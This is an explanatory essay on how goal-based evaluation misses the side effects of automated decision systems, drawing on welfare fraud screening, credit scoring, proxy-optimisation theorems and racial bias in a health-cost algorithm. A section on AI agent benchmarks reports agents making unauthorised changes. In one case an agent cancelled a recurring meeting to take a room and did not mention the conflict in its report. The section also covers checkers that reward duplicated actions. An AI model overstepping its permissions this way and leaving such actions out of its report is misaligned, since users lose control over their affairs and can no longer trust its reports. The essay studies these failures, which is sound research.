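# Unintended consequences of automated decision systems and why goal-based evaluation misses them

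## What it means to judge an automated decision system by its goal

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or gives officials scores or recommendations to help them decide. Welfare agencies use such systems to pick out benefit claims for checking, hospitals to spot patients at risk of a dangerous infection, employers to filter job applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial. The owner of a system usually judges it by how well it achieves its purpose, for example by how many incorrect claims it finds, how often its predictions come true, or how much money it saves. A system can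 pass that test and still intrude on people's privacy, treat some groups worse than others, or leave people unable to answer a suspicion against them. These are side effects, meaning effects outside the system's purpose, so a test of the purpose alone does not measure them.

The definition covers software that helps people decide, as well as software that acts alone. Canada's directive for federal departments applies when software makes or supports a judgment, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A program that only enforces a legal minimum age of 18 is not covered, because applying that rule never took judgment. The directive does cover a program that shows an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, even if the officer makes the final decision, and even if the program uses simple rules without machine learning.

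The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced the same question over credit scores. In the dispute behind *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret, and maintained that its clients made the decisions. The German court handling the case recognised that, on this view, SCHUFA would owe her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could give her none because it did not have the details. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that a score is itself an automated decision in so far as clients such as banks give it a determining role, according to its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

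### One case, from data to outcome

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) pays Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot cover their bills until the first payment can ask for an advance, and a machine learning model screens those requests for fraud. DWP's public record of the model, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how a case moves through the software and the office around it, and *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supplies a notation that fits these steps.

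Each request comes with data about the claim, X. The model uses X to compute a score, R(X) = E[Y | X], which is the expected value of an outcome Y for people with those data. If Y is 1 for a fraudulent request and 0 for an honest one, the score is the probability of fraud. The system labels a request "high risk" if R(X) is above a threshold, t. A DWP employee then reviews the evidence for each high-risk request and makes the decision, D, to approve or decline it. The claimant gets the money on time, late or not at all.

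DWP says the model makes no automated decisions, since a human always decides on the requests it refers. The employee who decides does not see the risk rating or know that the referral came from the model, and DWP mixes in randomly chosen cases to guard against bias in the review. These are real safeguards, but the model still determines who faces the review, which is already a consequence for the person concerned. The Canadian guide lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct among the administrative decisions that its directive covers.

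When officials do see a flag, its effect depends on how they respond. Steen, Timan and van de Poel (2021), in *Responsible innovation, anticipation and responsiveness*, imagine some police officers who always follow an algorithm's warnings, arguably becoming cogs in a machine, and others who always ignore them, so that the algorithm has no function. Most real officers fall in between. Two police forces could therefore use the same software, with the same accuracy, and treat the public quite differently. Accuracy, as Raji and colleagues point out, compares the prediction with the recorded outcome Y and leaves out D.

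### Objective, target variable and metric

The stated objective is what the owner says the system is for. For DWP, it is to stop fraudulent advances. Because a model can learn only from records, somebody has to choose a target variable, which is the recorded quantity the model learns to predict as a stand-in for the objective. DWP took its target variable from the outcomes of past advance requests. The metric is the number the owner reports as performance. As its headline metric, DWP reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than a random control group.

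A system's goal can differ considerably from the measure used to judge whether it was met. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if the official went on to refuse payment. But officials decide on the available evidence, so if one refused an honest claimant for lack of a document, the referral would still count as correct.

Model builders do not choose target variables only for how faithfully they represent the objective. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare, who often had to make do with existing data. The data scientists tried to satisfy five criteria: validity (whether the variable captures the thing of interest), simplicity, predictability, portability and the resources required. When a candidate variable proved too hard to predict,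 some swapped it for another. This is a sensible response to constraints, but it means that a model may predict its target well partly because its builders chose one that was easy to predict.

Goal-based evaluation judges a system only by how far it achieves its stated objective. *Who Needs Goals?* (Youker, Zielinski and colleagues, 2016) describes four steps: identify the goals, turn them into something measurable, measure performance, and compare it with the goals. This approach has dominated the evaluation of public programmes since the 1940s. It can reveal that a programme achieves nothing or makes the targeted problem worse, because both results appear in the quantity being measured, but it can miss side effects that appear elsewhere. Youker and colleagues cite a later assessment that early evaluators took the choice of outcomes as given, which shut off debate about side effects. In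 1972, the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed that evaluators instead deliberately avoid learning the goals.

### A city screens 10,000 applications

In a hypothetical example, a city receives 10,000 welfare applications, of which 700 contain something that needs checking. Its screening tool flags 1,000 applications, and 500 of those flags are correct. The remaining counts follow by subtraction and complete a confusion matrix, a table that compares which applications the tool flagged with which ones needed checking.

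| | Needs checking | Does not need checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,800 | 9,000 |
| Total | 700 | 9,300 | 10,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all applications that the tool sorts correctly: (500 + 8,800) / 10,000, or 93%. Flagging nobody would also be 93% accurate, because it would be wrong about the 700 applications with problems and right about the other 9,300. Most applications are in order, so a tool can score well on accuracy by flagging few people or none. This tool scores no better than flagging nobody because its 500 correct flags are offset by 500 false positives, people it flags wrongly.

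A competent evaluator would therefore turn to the hit rate, the share of flagged applications that needed checking. The tool's hit rate is 50%, while an official who drew 1,000 files at random would expect to find 70 that needed checking, or 7%. The tool also catches 500 of the 700 applications that needed checking, or 71%, so it is a clear success by the city's own goal.

The two policies with equal accuracy each make 700 mistakes, but those mistakes affect different people. If the city flags nobody, all 700 are applications that it should have checked and did not, so the cost falls mainly on public funds. With the tool, 200 mistakes are of that sort, and the other 500 are investigations of people whose applications were in order. The hit rate reflects those 500 investigations, but only as wasted effort by investigators. It leaves out the effect on applicants, who may miss a rent payment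 because they were investigated.

### Unintended effects that somebody foresaw

The city does not want to investigate those 500 people, but the investigations were foreseeable. Anyone who tested the tool on old applications would have seen that about half its flags were wrong.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton began the study of such effects with his 1936 essay "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". He asked why deliberate action, especially by organisations with explicit purposes, so often has results that nobody expected. The causes include ignorance and error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider any other, or hold values that seem to require the action whatever its consequences. And a public prediction can change the behaviour that it predicts. The wish for an immediate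 result is closest to the problem with goal-based evaluation, because an organisation that measures only the result it wants makes ignoring other results part of its procedure.

In 1936 Merton wrote about "unanticipated" consequences. In his later book *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he used "unintended" as if it meant the same thing, and most social scientists followed. Critics have since objected that unanticipated effects are always unintended, but unintended effects are sometimes anticipated. A doctor who prescribes a drug, for example, expects its side effects, does not want them, and weighs them against the cure. Treating the two words as synonyms hides such effects, and it can be convenient for officials because it makes their choices look like ignorance.

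Many unintended side effects of automated decisions can be foreseen. Steen and colleagues note that accuracy can conflict with privacy, because a machine learning model typically needs a lot of data about many people to become accurate. An agency that asks for more accuracy can therefore expect some loss of privacy. Other effects may be hard to predict, and Steen and colleagues stress that even good intentions and careful work can lead to harm. Better forecasting helps with effects that nobody foresaw, but when planners expected and accepted an effect, the useful questions are who weighed it, against what, and whether the people who bear it had any say.

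### Compared with what?

The effect of a system is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Raji and colleagues write Z = 1 for a workflow with the system and Z = 0 for one without it. For any outcome W, the average effect of the system is E[W(1) − W(0)], where W(1) is a person's outcome with the system and W(0) is the same person's outcome without it. Nobody can observe both, so an evaluator has to estimate at least one, for instance from a comparable group. Goal-based evaluation restricts W to the stated objective. A full account would also let W be the number of days an applicant waits or the number of honest people who face questions.

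The choice of baseline can determine whether the same result counts as a harm or a benefit. If the invented city used to check nobody, the tool has created 500 needless investigations. If the city used to check 1,000 files at random, the tool has reduced needless investigations from about 930 to 500. If it used to check every application, the tool has spared 8,800 honest applicants an investigation, and the other 500 would have been investigated anyway.

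DWP's figures rely on different baselines. Before it introduced the model, DWP required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. However, the claim that the model is three times as effective compares it with random selection. The department also reports that honest claimants whom the model refers wait a median of one day longer than those whose requests it approves automatically. Both comparisons are legitimate for their own purposes, but neither measures the change from the old appointments to the present system.

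The older process may also have been unfair, and comparing software with a perfectly fair official uses a baseline that no city has. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is usually a mix of fixed rules and officials' discretion. In pretrial release, it is the judge's own view of the defendant, and whether scores make the resulting decisions more or less biased is an open question. In housing, research they discuss found that priority rules for vouchers mixed health needs with local ties and traditional ideas about which poor people deserve help.

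A simple before-and-after comparison does not isolate the effect of new software, because the software often arrives with other reforms. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment in 2017, but they warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from wider changes in how prosecutors work.

### The rights at stake

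Some side effects involve fundamental rights, which the law protects even when infringing them would serve a useful goal. European law provides a list of these rights, much of it in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The CJEU set out the relevant GDPR articles in its SCHUFA judgment.

- Privacy and data protection require an organisation to collect personal data for a specified purpose and to use no more than that purpose needs.
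- Non-discrimination protects people from worse treatment on grounds such as ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation, including treatment that has this effect without anyone intending it.
- Good administration obliges a public body to hear people before it decides against them and to give them its reasons.
- Human intervention lets a person who faces certain wholly automated decisions with serious effects bring in a human being, put their side and contest the result.
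- An effective remedy gives a person access to a court that can properly review what the authority did.

None of these appears in the city's confusion matrix. The 500 people it counts as false positives might have waited an afternoon or three months. The city might have opened their bank records or only reread their forms. They might come from every part of the city or mostly from one minority. They might have received a letter explaining the problem, or their money might not have arrived and no one told them why. Accuracy would be 93% and the hit rate 50% in every case.

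The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports in *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* that the model has saved an estimated £4.4 million since May 2022. DWP also looked beyond this headline figure and found that the model referred too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review, which made them more likely to have to find extra evidence for their claims. DWP judged the concerns minimal, kept the model running and undertook to retrain it. It justified this partly by the median delay of one day. A median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and the people in those cases had asked for an advance because they needed money before their first payment.

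## Why pursuing an incomplete objective can damage what it leaves out

A test can leave something out without harming it. The invented city's hit rate does not include how long honest applicants wait, but it could in principle rise without changing that wait. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to determine when harm to the omitted things is certain. The model covers any system that optimizes hard for an objective that is correct but incomplete.

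### Several values and one limit

In the model, a person or organisation values L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The total value of a state s is its utility, U(s). A resource limit, C(s) ≤ 0, restricts which states are possible. C rises with every attribute, so once the system reaches the limit, it cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

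The owner gives an automated system a proxy objective that includes only J of the L attributes. The system then raises the proxy step by step as far as the limit allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content online. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. They put only the first two in the proxy, partly because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The shared resource is users' attention and screen space.

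A welfare office with limited staff hours also fits this description. Managers who want to find more incorrect claims can move staff from answering applicants' questions to investigating claims. A screening model only produces scores, so the optimiser here is the whole office, including the people who set the threshold and assign the work.

### What the theorems establish

By Theorem 1, if the system's changes settle at a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that state. The theorem requires a continuous proxy that rises with each included attribute, and a continuous resource limit that every attribute counts towards. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resource to raise an included attribute. That would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final.

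Ending at the floor may do little harm if the floor is high enough. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the harm has no bound. For every level of utility u, the set of possible states worth at least u must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity within the set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, full optimisation eventually brings utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. If the condition fails, there is at least one incomplete proxy that a system can push as high as possible while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

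Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), the extra utility from devoting one more unit of the resource to it. Given some technical assumptions, the condition holds if sensitivity falls towards zero as each attribute grows. The system keeps using the resource on attributes where another unit adds almost no utility, and takes it from attributes where it would add a lot. But if gaining a unit of one attribute always meant giving up exactly one unit of another, and the owner valued them equally, the system could swap them forever without changing total utility.

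### Four attributes whose squares sum to 100

Suppose total value is the sum of four attributes, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The attributes start at (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), and the proxy is the sum of the first two. The system raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally as needed to stay within the limit.

| | Each included attribute | Each omitted attribute | Proxy | Total value |
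|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Highest total | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Total back at its starting level | 6.4 | 3.0 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

An attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 1/6 for the included attributes and 1/12.8 for the omitted ones, so the resource does about twice as much good on the included attributes, where the proxy directs it. This advantage disappears when all four attributes reach 5, and every further step does more harm than good.

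A reviewer who checked the system when the proxy was at 10 would have found that total value had also risen, and might reasonably have concluded that the proxy was a good guide. The proxy's last gain of 1.3, from 12.8 to 14.1, would look like further progress, but the two omitted attributes lose a total of 6.0 over the same period.

The damage is finite because no attribute can fall below zero. From a bad enough start, such as (10, 0, 0, 0) with a total of 10, even fully optimising the first two attributes would raise the total. The unlimited loss in Theorem 2 requires a much lower floor and a limit under which lowering an attribute always frees some resource. A limit on squares does not meet the second condition below zero, because a value of −3 uses as much as a value of 3.

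### When the loss does not follow

The argument fails at its first step if the included and omitted attributes draw on separate resources. Lowering an omitted attribute then frees no resources for raising the proxy, so the system gains nothing by doing it. The system also gains nothing by protecting the omitted attribute, so it could still damage that attribute by accident.

Mild optimisation also avoids the loss. In the example, a system that stopped when the proxy reached 10 would leave total value at its maximum. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for limiting how hard a system optimises an objective that may be wrong. The stopping point is hard to choose because nothing in the proxy changes at 10, so someone has to look at the omitted attributes to find it.

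Another option is to hold the omitted attributes constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that increasing a suitably chosen proxy then also increases utility. But the possible increase can be small. With the omitted attributes fixed at 6.4, the system in the example could raise total value only from 18.80 to 18.81, because the world started almost at the limit.

The owner can also revise the objective along the way. This does not help if the system might destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because the only safe choice is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise an included one. The owner puts the most sensitive attributes in the proxy, lets the system make small changes, and rechecks the sensitivities. Each round improves the outcome until the sensitivities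 are equal, which in the example happens at (5, 5, 5, 5). For this to work, the owner must know how much each attribute matters at every step, be able to interrupt the system, and react faster than the system changes the world.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes replacing the single objective with several proxies, each with its own data and its own threshold for acceptable loss. In the four-attribute example, keeping each of the last two attributes at 4 or above would let the first two rise to about 5.8 and leave total value at 19.7. The threshold does not have to be exact to prevent most of the damage, but someone has to think of an attribute before they can set a threshold for it.

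### Goodhart's law

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy measures the included attributes perfectly. Goodhart's law covers the case where the measure is imperfect. Its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*).

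*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple version of the law, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error, or the difference between them. Choosing the cases with the highest M means choosing partly for a high G and partly for a large positive error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme errors are rare and Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, large errors dominate the highest scores, and among those scores M and G are negatively correlated. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as the tail of the errors gets thicker, strong optimisation goes from being useless to lowering the expected value of the goal.

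Earlier proofs assumed that the error was independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and find that the nature of the effect does not change when both the error and the goal have thin tails. A screening tool's scores can correlate well with the goal across all applications but poorly among the highest-scoring ones, which are the ones the office acts on.

### Counting the changes that AI agents make

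The theorems do not show how often real systems damage what their objectives leave out. This is hard to measure in a welfare office, because nobody records every effect of a decision. It is easier to study in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, because a computer can log each change they make. The agents in the following tests do office and computing work rather than make decisions about people, so their error rates do not carry over to welfare or policing.

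*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), published in October, introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Its measure of side effects, "collateral damage", is a difference between sets:

CD = W ∖ (E ∪ I)

W is the set of changes the agent made, E is the set the user explicitly authorised, and I is a small allowance for bookkeeping, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. Any change in W that is in neither E nor I is unauthorised. A separate check replays the agent's changes on the original data and tests whether the requested result is there. Both checks are fixed programs, with no language model acting as judge.

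The designers built the tasks around four traps: an ambiguous request, a look-alike target, a change that spreads to other people, and a chance to do more than the user asked. They combined each trap with four arrangements of the data, from isolated items to records spread across several tools. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a technical fault that also has an open internal ticket. Four of the eleven models replied and also commented on the ticket. Their runs pass the goal check, but the authorisation check records the comment as a change that nobody asked for.

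Each of the 11 models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs included unauthorised changes. Most of these runs came from the 45 ambiguous tasks, such as a request to forward an email when two emails match the description. The agent should ask for clarification in these tasks, so any change counts as a violation. They also have no goal condition, so every run counts as successful. Excluding them, 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%, 95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%) included an unauthorised change. This figure is the better estimate of how often successful runs have side effects.

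Goal success rates did little to distinguish careful models from careless ones. DeepSeek V3.2 met the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 met the goal in 88.1% and made unauthorised changes in 7.5%. These rates describe an earlier generation of models.

SABench counts breaches of permission, but a breach may be harmless, and what counts as a breach is open to dispute. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the share of all runs with a violation falls from 15.2% to 7.6%.

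In a test of three models on 115 tasks, agents committed 52% to 71% fewer violations when told to ask before making an external change or changing anything the user had not named. Their goal success also fell by 13 to 17 percentage points, which is all that an evaluator looking only at the goal would have seen. Training alone may not teach agents to ask. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained versions learned to ask when a request left the intended contact unclear.

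### When two tasks need the same resource

Few of SABench's violations are trade-offs of the kind in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Commenting on a ticket, for example, doesn't free anything needed for the email reply. *CLASHBENCH* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the model, with 268 cases in which one task already holds a resource that a second task requires, such as memory, a file lock or a meeting room. The agent receives the second task and can stop the first, but doesn't have permission to do so. The researchers kept a case only if the second task worked when the resource was free, ran into trouble when the first task held it, and worked again after its release.

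Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and caused another task to fail in 44.5% of runs. One agent, asked to book an eight-seat room, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to get it and reported only that it had booked the room and sent the invitations. The rate was 13.9% when the tasks competed for capacity they could share at reduced performance, and 54.5% when one task held a lock or reservation. This fits the theoretical model, in which the damage comes from a binding limit, although the cases also differ in other ways.

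Agents often noticed the conflict and went ahead anyway. In 31.9% of the successful takeovers that Xie and colleagues audited, the agent's final message mentioned neither the conflict nor how the agent had handled it, so a user who relied on that message would have thought the task had gone normally. When agents were also asked to avoid affecting existing work, the takeover rate was still 38.2%. These figures come from a stress test in which every case contains a conflict by design, so they do not estimate how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

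### Tests that overlook extra changes

Most tests of AI agents do not look for side effects this closely. A program checks whether the agent completed the task, and developers may use the result as the reward when they train new agents. A complete check covers both the postcondition, that the requested change happened, and the frame condition, that nothing else changed.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined the checkers of two widely used tests by adding errors by hand to correct runs and seeing which errors passed. AppWorld simulates everyday apps. In one of its tasks, the agent has to request money from three coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. A run that sent one of the requests twice passed because the checker did not count the requests. Such duplicates passed in six of the 48 tasks examined. WorkArena uses forms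 in business software. When its checker ran once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs that filled in a field nobody had asked for. When it ran after every entry, it caught most of the extra fields but still missed text and reference fields that the agent filled in last.

The same checkers were very good at judging whether a run had met the goal. They rejected 252 of the 261 runs with missing or incorrect work, and the other nine were harmless because the form's default value was already correct. Abrich wrote the errors after reading the checkers' code, so the counts show that the gaps exist but don't measure how common they are.

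Adding one line per task template to count new records rejected all six AppWorld duplicates and still accepted the correct runs. This repair is easy once somebody knows which side effect to look for. Until then, three published training methods that use the payment task would give the duplicate the same maximum reward as the correct run, so training would neither encourage nor correct the error. Abrich did not train an agent, so it remains unknown whether training would lead one to exploit the gap.

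### Penalties for side effects

Researchers have also tried to discourage side effects without listing them in advance. The work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward for the task:

total reward = r − β · d(s; s′)

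Here r is the task reward, s is the current state and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Relative reachability defines d by the options that the agent has closed off:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. Breaking a vase makes every state where that vase is intact unreachable, so the agent gets a penalty even if the designer never thought about vases. The penalty is larger if the agent breaks a hundred vases.

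Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises an action a by

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could go on to achieve goal i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random, because breaking things gets in the way of many goals at once. In small grid worlds, five random goals were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), one random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in a more complex setting.

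Both methods depend on the baseline, as any estimate of an effect does. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, a badly chosen baseline made the agent behave worse than it did with no penalty. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to its own destination. If the baseline is the starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt to prevent it. This agent scored 0 on a scale where 1 is ideal, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

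Another baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, but fails when the agent's task is to save a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so saving it counts as a lasting deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This solved both problems. The penalties also achieved their main purpose. An agent with no penalty pushed a box irretrievably into a corner, while agents with either method took a slightly longer path to avoid doing so.

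*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) shows that the stepwise baseline has its own failures. Doing nothing is a poor standard for a system driving a car on a highway, because the car would crash. The baseline can also remove an agent's incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. If an agent opens the door to leave the house and the wind will then knock over a vase, the agent takes the penalty when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. Where small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty may stop the agent from acting at all. *RLVP* (2026) reports this "inaction trap" in more recent training, where agents that received a penalty but no reward for the outcome never completed the task.

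A penalty on change also assumes the world is already roughly as people want it. Lindner and colleagues point out that an impact can be neutral or good. If a welfare office had always kept applicants waiting for months, paying them promptly would count as a large deviation.

For many automated decisions, the penalties also measure the wrong person's options. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that attainable utility preservation tracks changes in the agent's own ability to pursue other goals. A welfare office can usually reinstate a benefit it stopped by mistake, so a penalty based on the office's options would be small, even though the applicant may have lost their home in the meantime.

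## When the quantity predicted is not the thing that matters

A system can also miss its goal without any sign of this in its test results if the variable it predicts differs from what its owner cares about. The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, which outside researchers rarely get.

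### How benefit became need, and need became cost

The algorithm helps choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. That benefit can't be recorded, because it is the difference between how a patient would fare with the programme and without it, so health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The records contain no single measure of need either, so the developer used total medical spending in the following year as a proxy.

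Benefit and cost are imperfect substitutes for need. A very sick patient may benefit little because extra nursing cannot help, and a patient with a high need has a low cost if they go without treatment. Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as need, a construct. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the construct, and label bias is a systematic gap between the recorded target (the "label") and the outcome that matters.

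The developer's choice was reasonable. The programmes aim partly to reduce costs, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies have built similar tools. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it also measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

The preference for easily predicted targets that Guerdan and colleagues found may come partly from how data scientists judge their work. Several interviewees had hard cut-offs for predictive performance but were more flexible about validity. One used an AUC cut-off of 0.7 to decide whether to go ahead with a project. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that standards for performance are stricter because performance can be summarized in one number,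 while assessing validity takes several kinds of evidence.

A target can also disadvantage a group even when the records are accurate. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of an employer that defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background live further from work on average, and are late more often as a result, this definition puts them at a disadvantage even if they do the job better.

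### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm did not use race as an input. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors were asked to consider those above the 55th for it.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

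The scores nevertheless predicted costs about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The problem was that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to lower trust in the health system and worse treatment within it, but their data do not separate these causes.

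A simulation estimated the effect on enrolment by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model would probably not reach 46.5%, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict, which no model has in advance.

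### Why the usual test finds nothing wrong

Suppose hospitals spend $2,000 a year on each chronic condition for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs to the dollar will give the same score, $8,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Comparing its predictions with actual costs will show no error, either overall or within each group, so more data or a better algorithm would not remove this disparity.

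R is the score, C is cost and H is health. The usual test checks whether E[C | R], the average cost at a given score, is the same for both groups. A fair ranking by need requires E[H | R], the average health at a given score, to be the same for both groups. E[C | R] can be exactly equal across the groups while E[H | R] differs, and this cannot be detected from cost records alone because they do not contain H. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites earlier research showing that fairness checks against a recorded target can mislead when the target is an error-prone stand-in.

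### What happened with other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models that differed only in the target they predicted. They tested each model on patients outside its training data and looked at those with the highest 3% of scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
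| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, so a buyer comparing their accuracy would have seen modest differences. However, the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first model to the third. An owner who mainly wants to find expensive patients would do worse with the third model than the first, because its top group accounts for less of the total cost. But the programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises and do not reduce costs overall, which weakens the case for total cost as the target.

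Doctors had a say in enrolment but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

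### Arrests as a stand-in for crime

Hospitals can replace cost with a better measure because they have records of illness, but courts have no comparable record of crime. Tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend usually learn from rearrests, which depend on what the police do as well as what the defendant does.

Suppose residents of two neighbourhoods each commit six minor offences a year on average. Police make an arrest for one offence in two in the first neighbourhood and one in four in the second. Last year they arrested one man from each neighbourhood twice, which suggests that the first man committed about four offences and the second about eight. If both men move halfway back towards the average, they will commit five and seven offences next year, and police will arrest the first man 2.5 times on average and the second 1.75 times. A model that uses neighbourhood as an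 input will correctly predict more arrests for the first man, but a judge who reads the score as a risk of crime will wrongly expect him to commit more offences. Without that input, the model would give the two men equal scores, which is closer to the truth.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, turn this into a rule. Among people who are alike on the other inputs, an input may be correlated with the recorded target in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. If so, and if its effect on the prediction is linear, leaving it out improves predictions of the true outcome, even though it worsens predictions of the target. Applying the rule requires some knowledge of the true outcome. In data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had to simulate offending, and whether including neighbourhood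 as an input improved the predictions depended on how they assumed it was related to crime.

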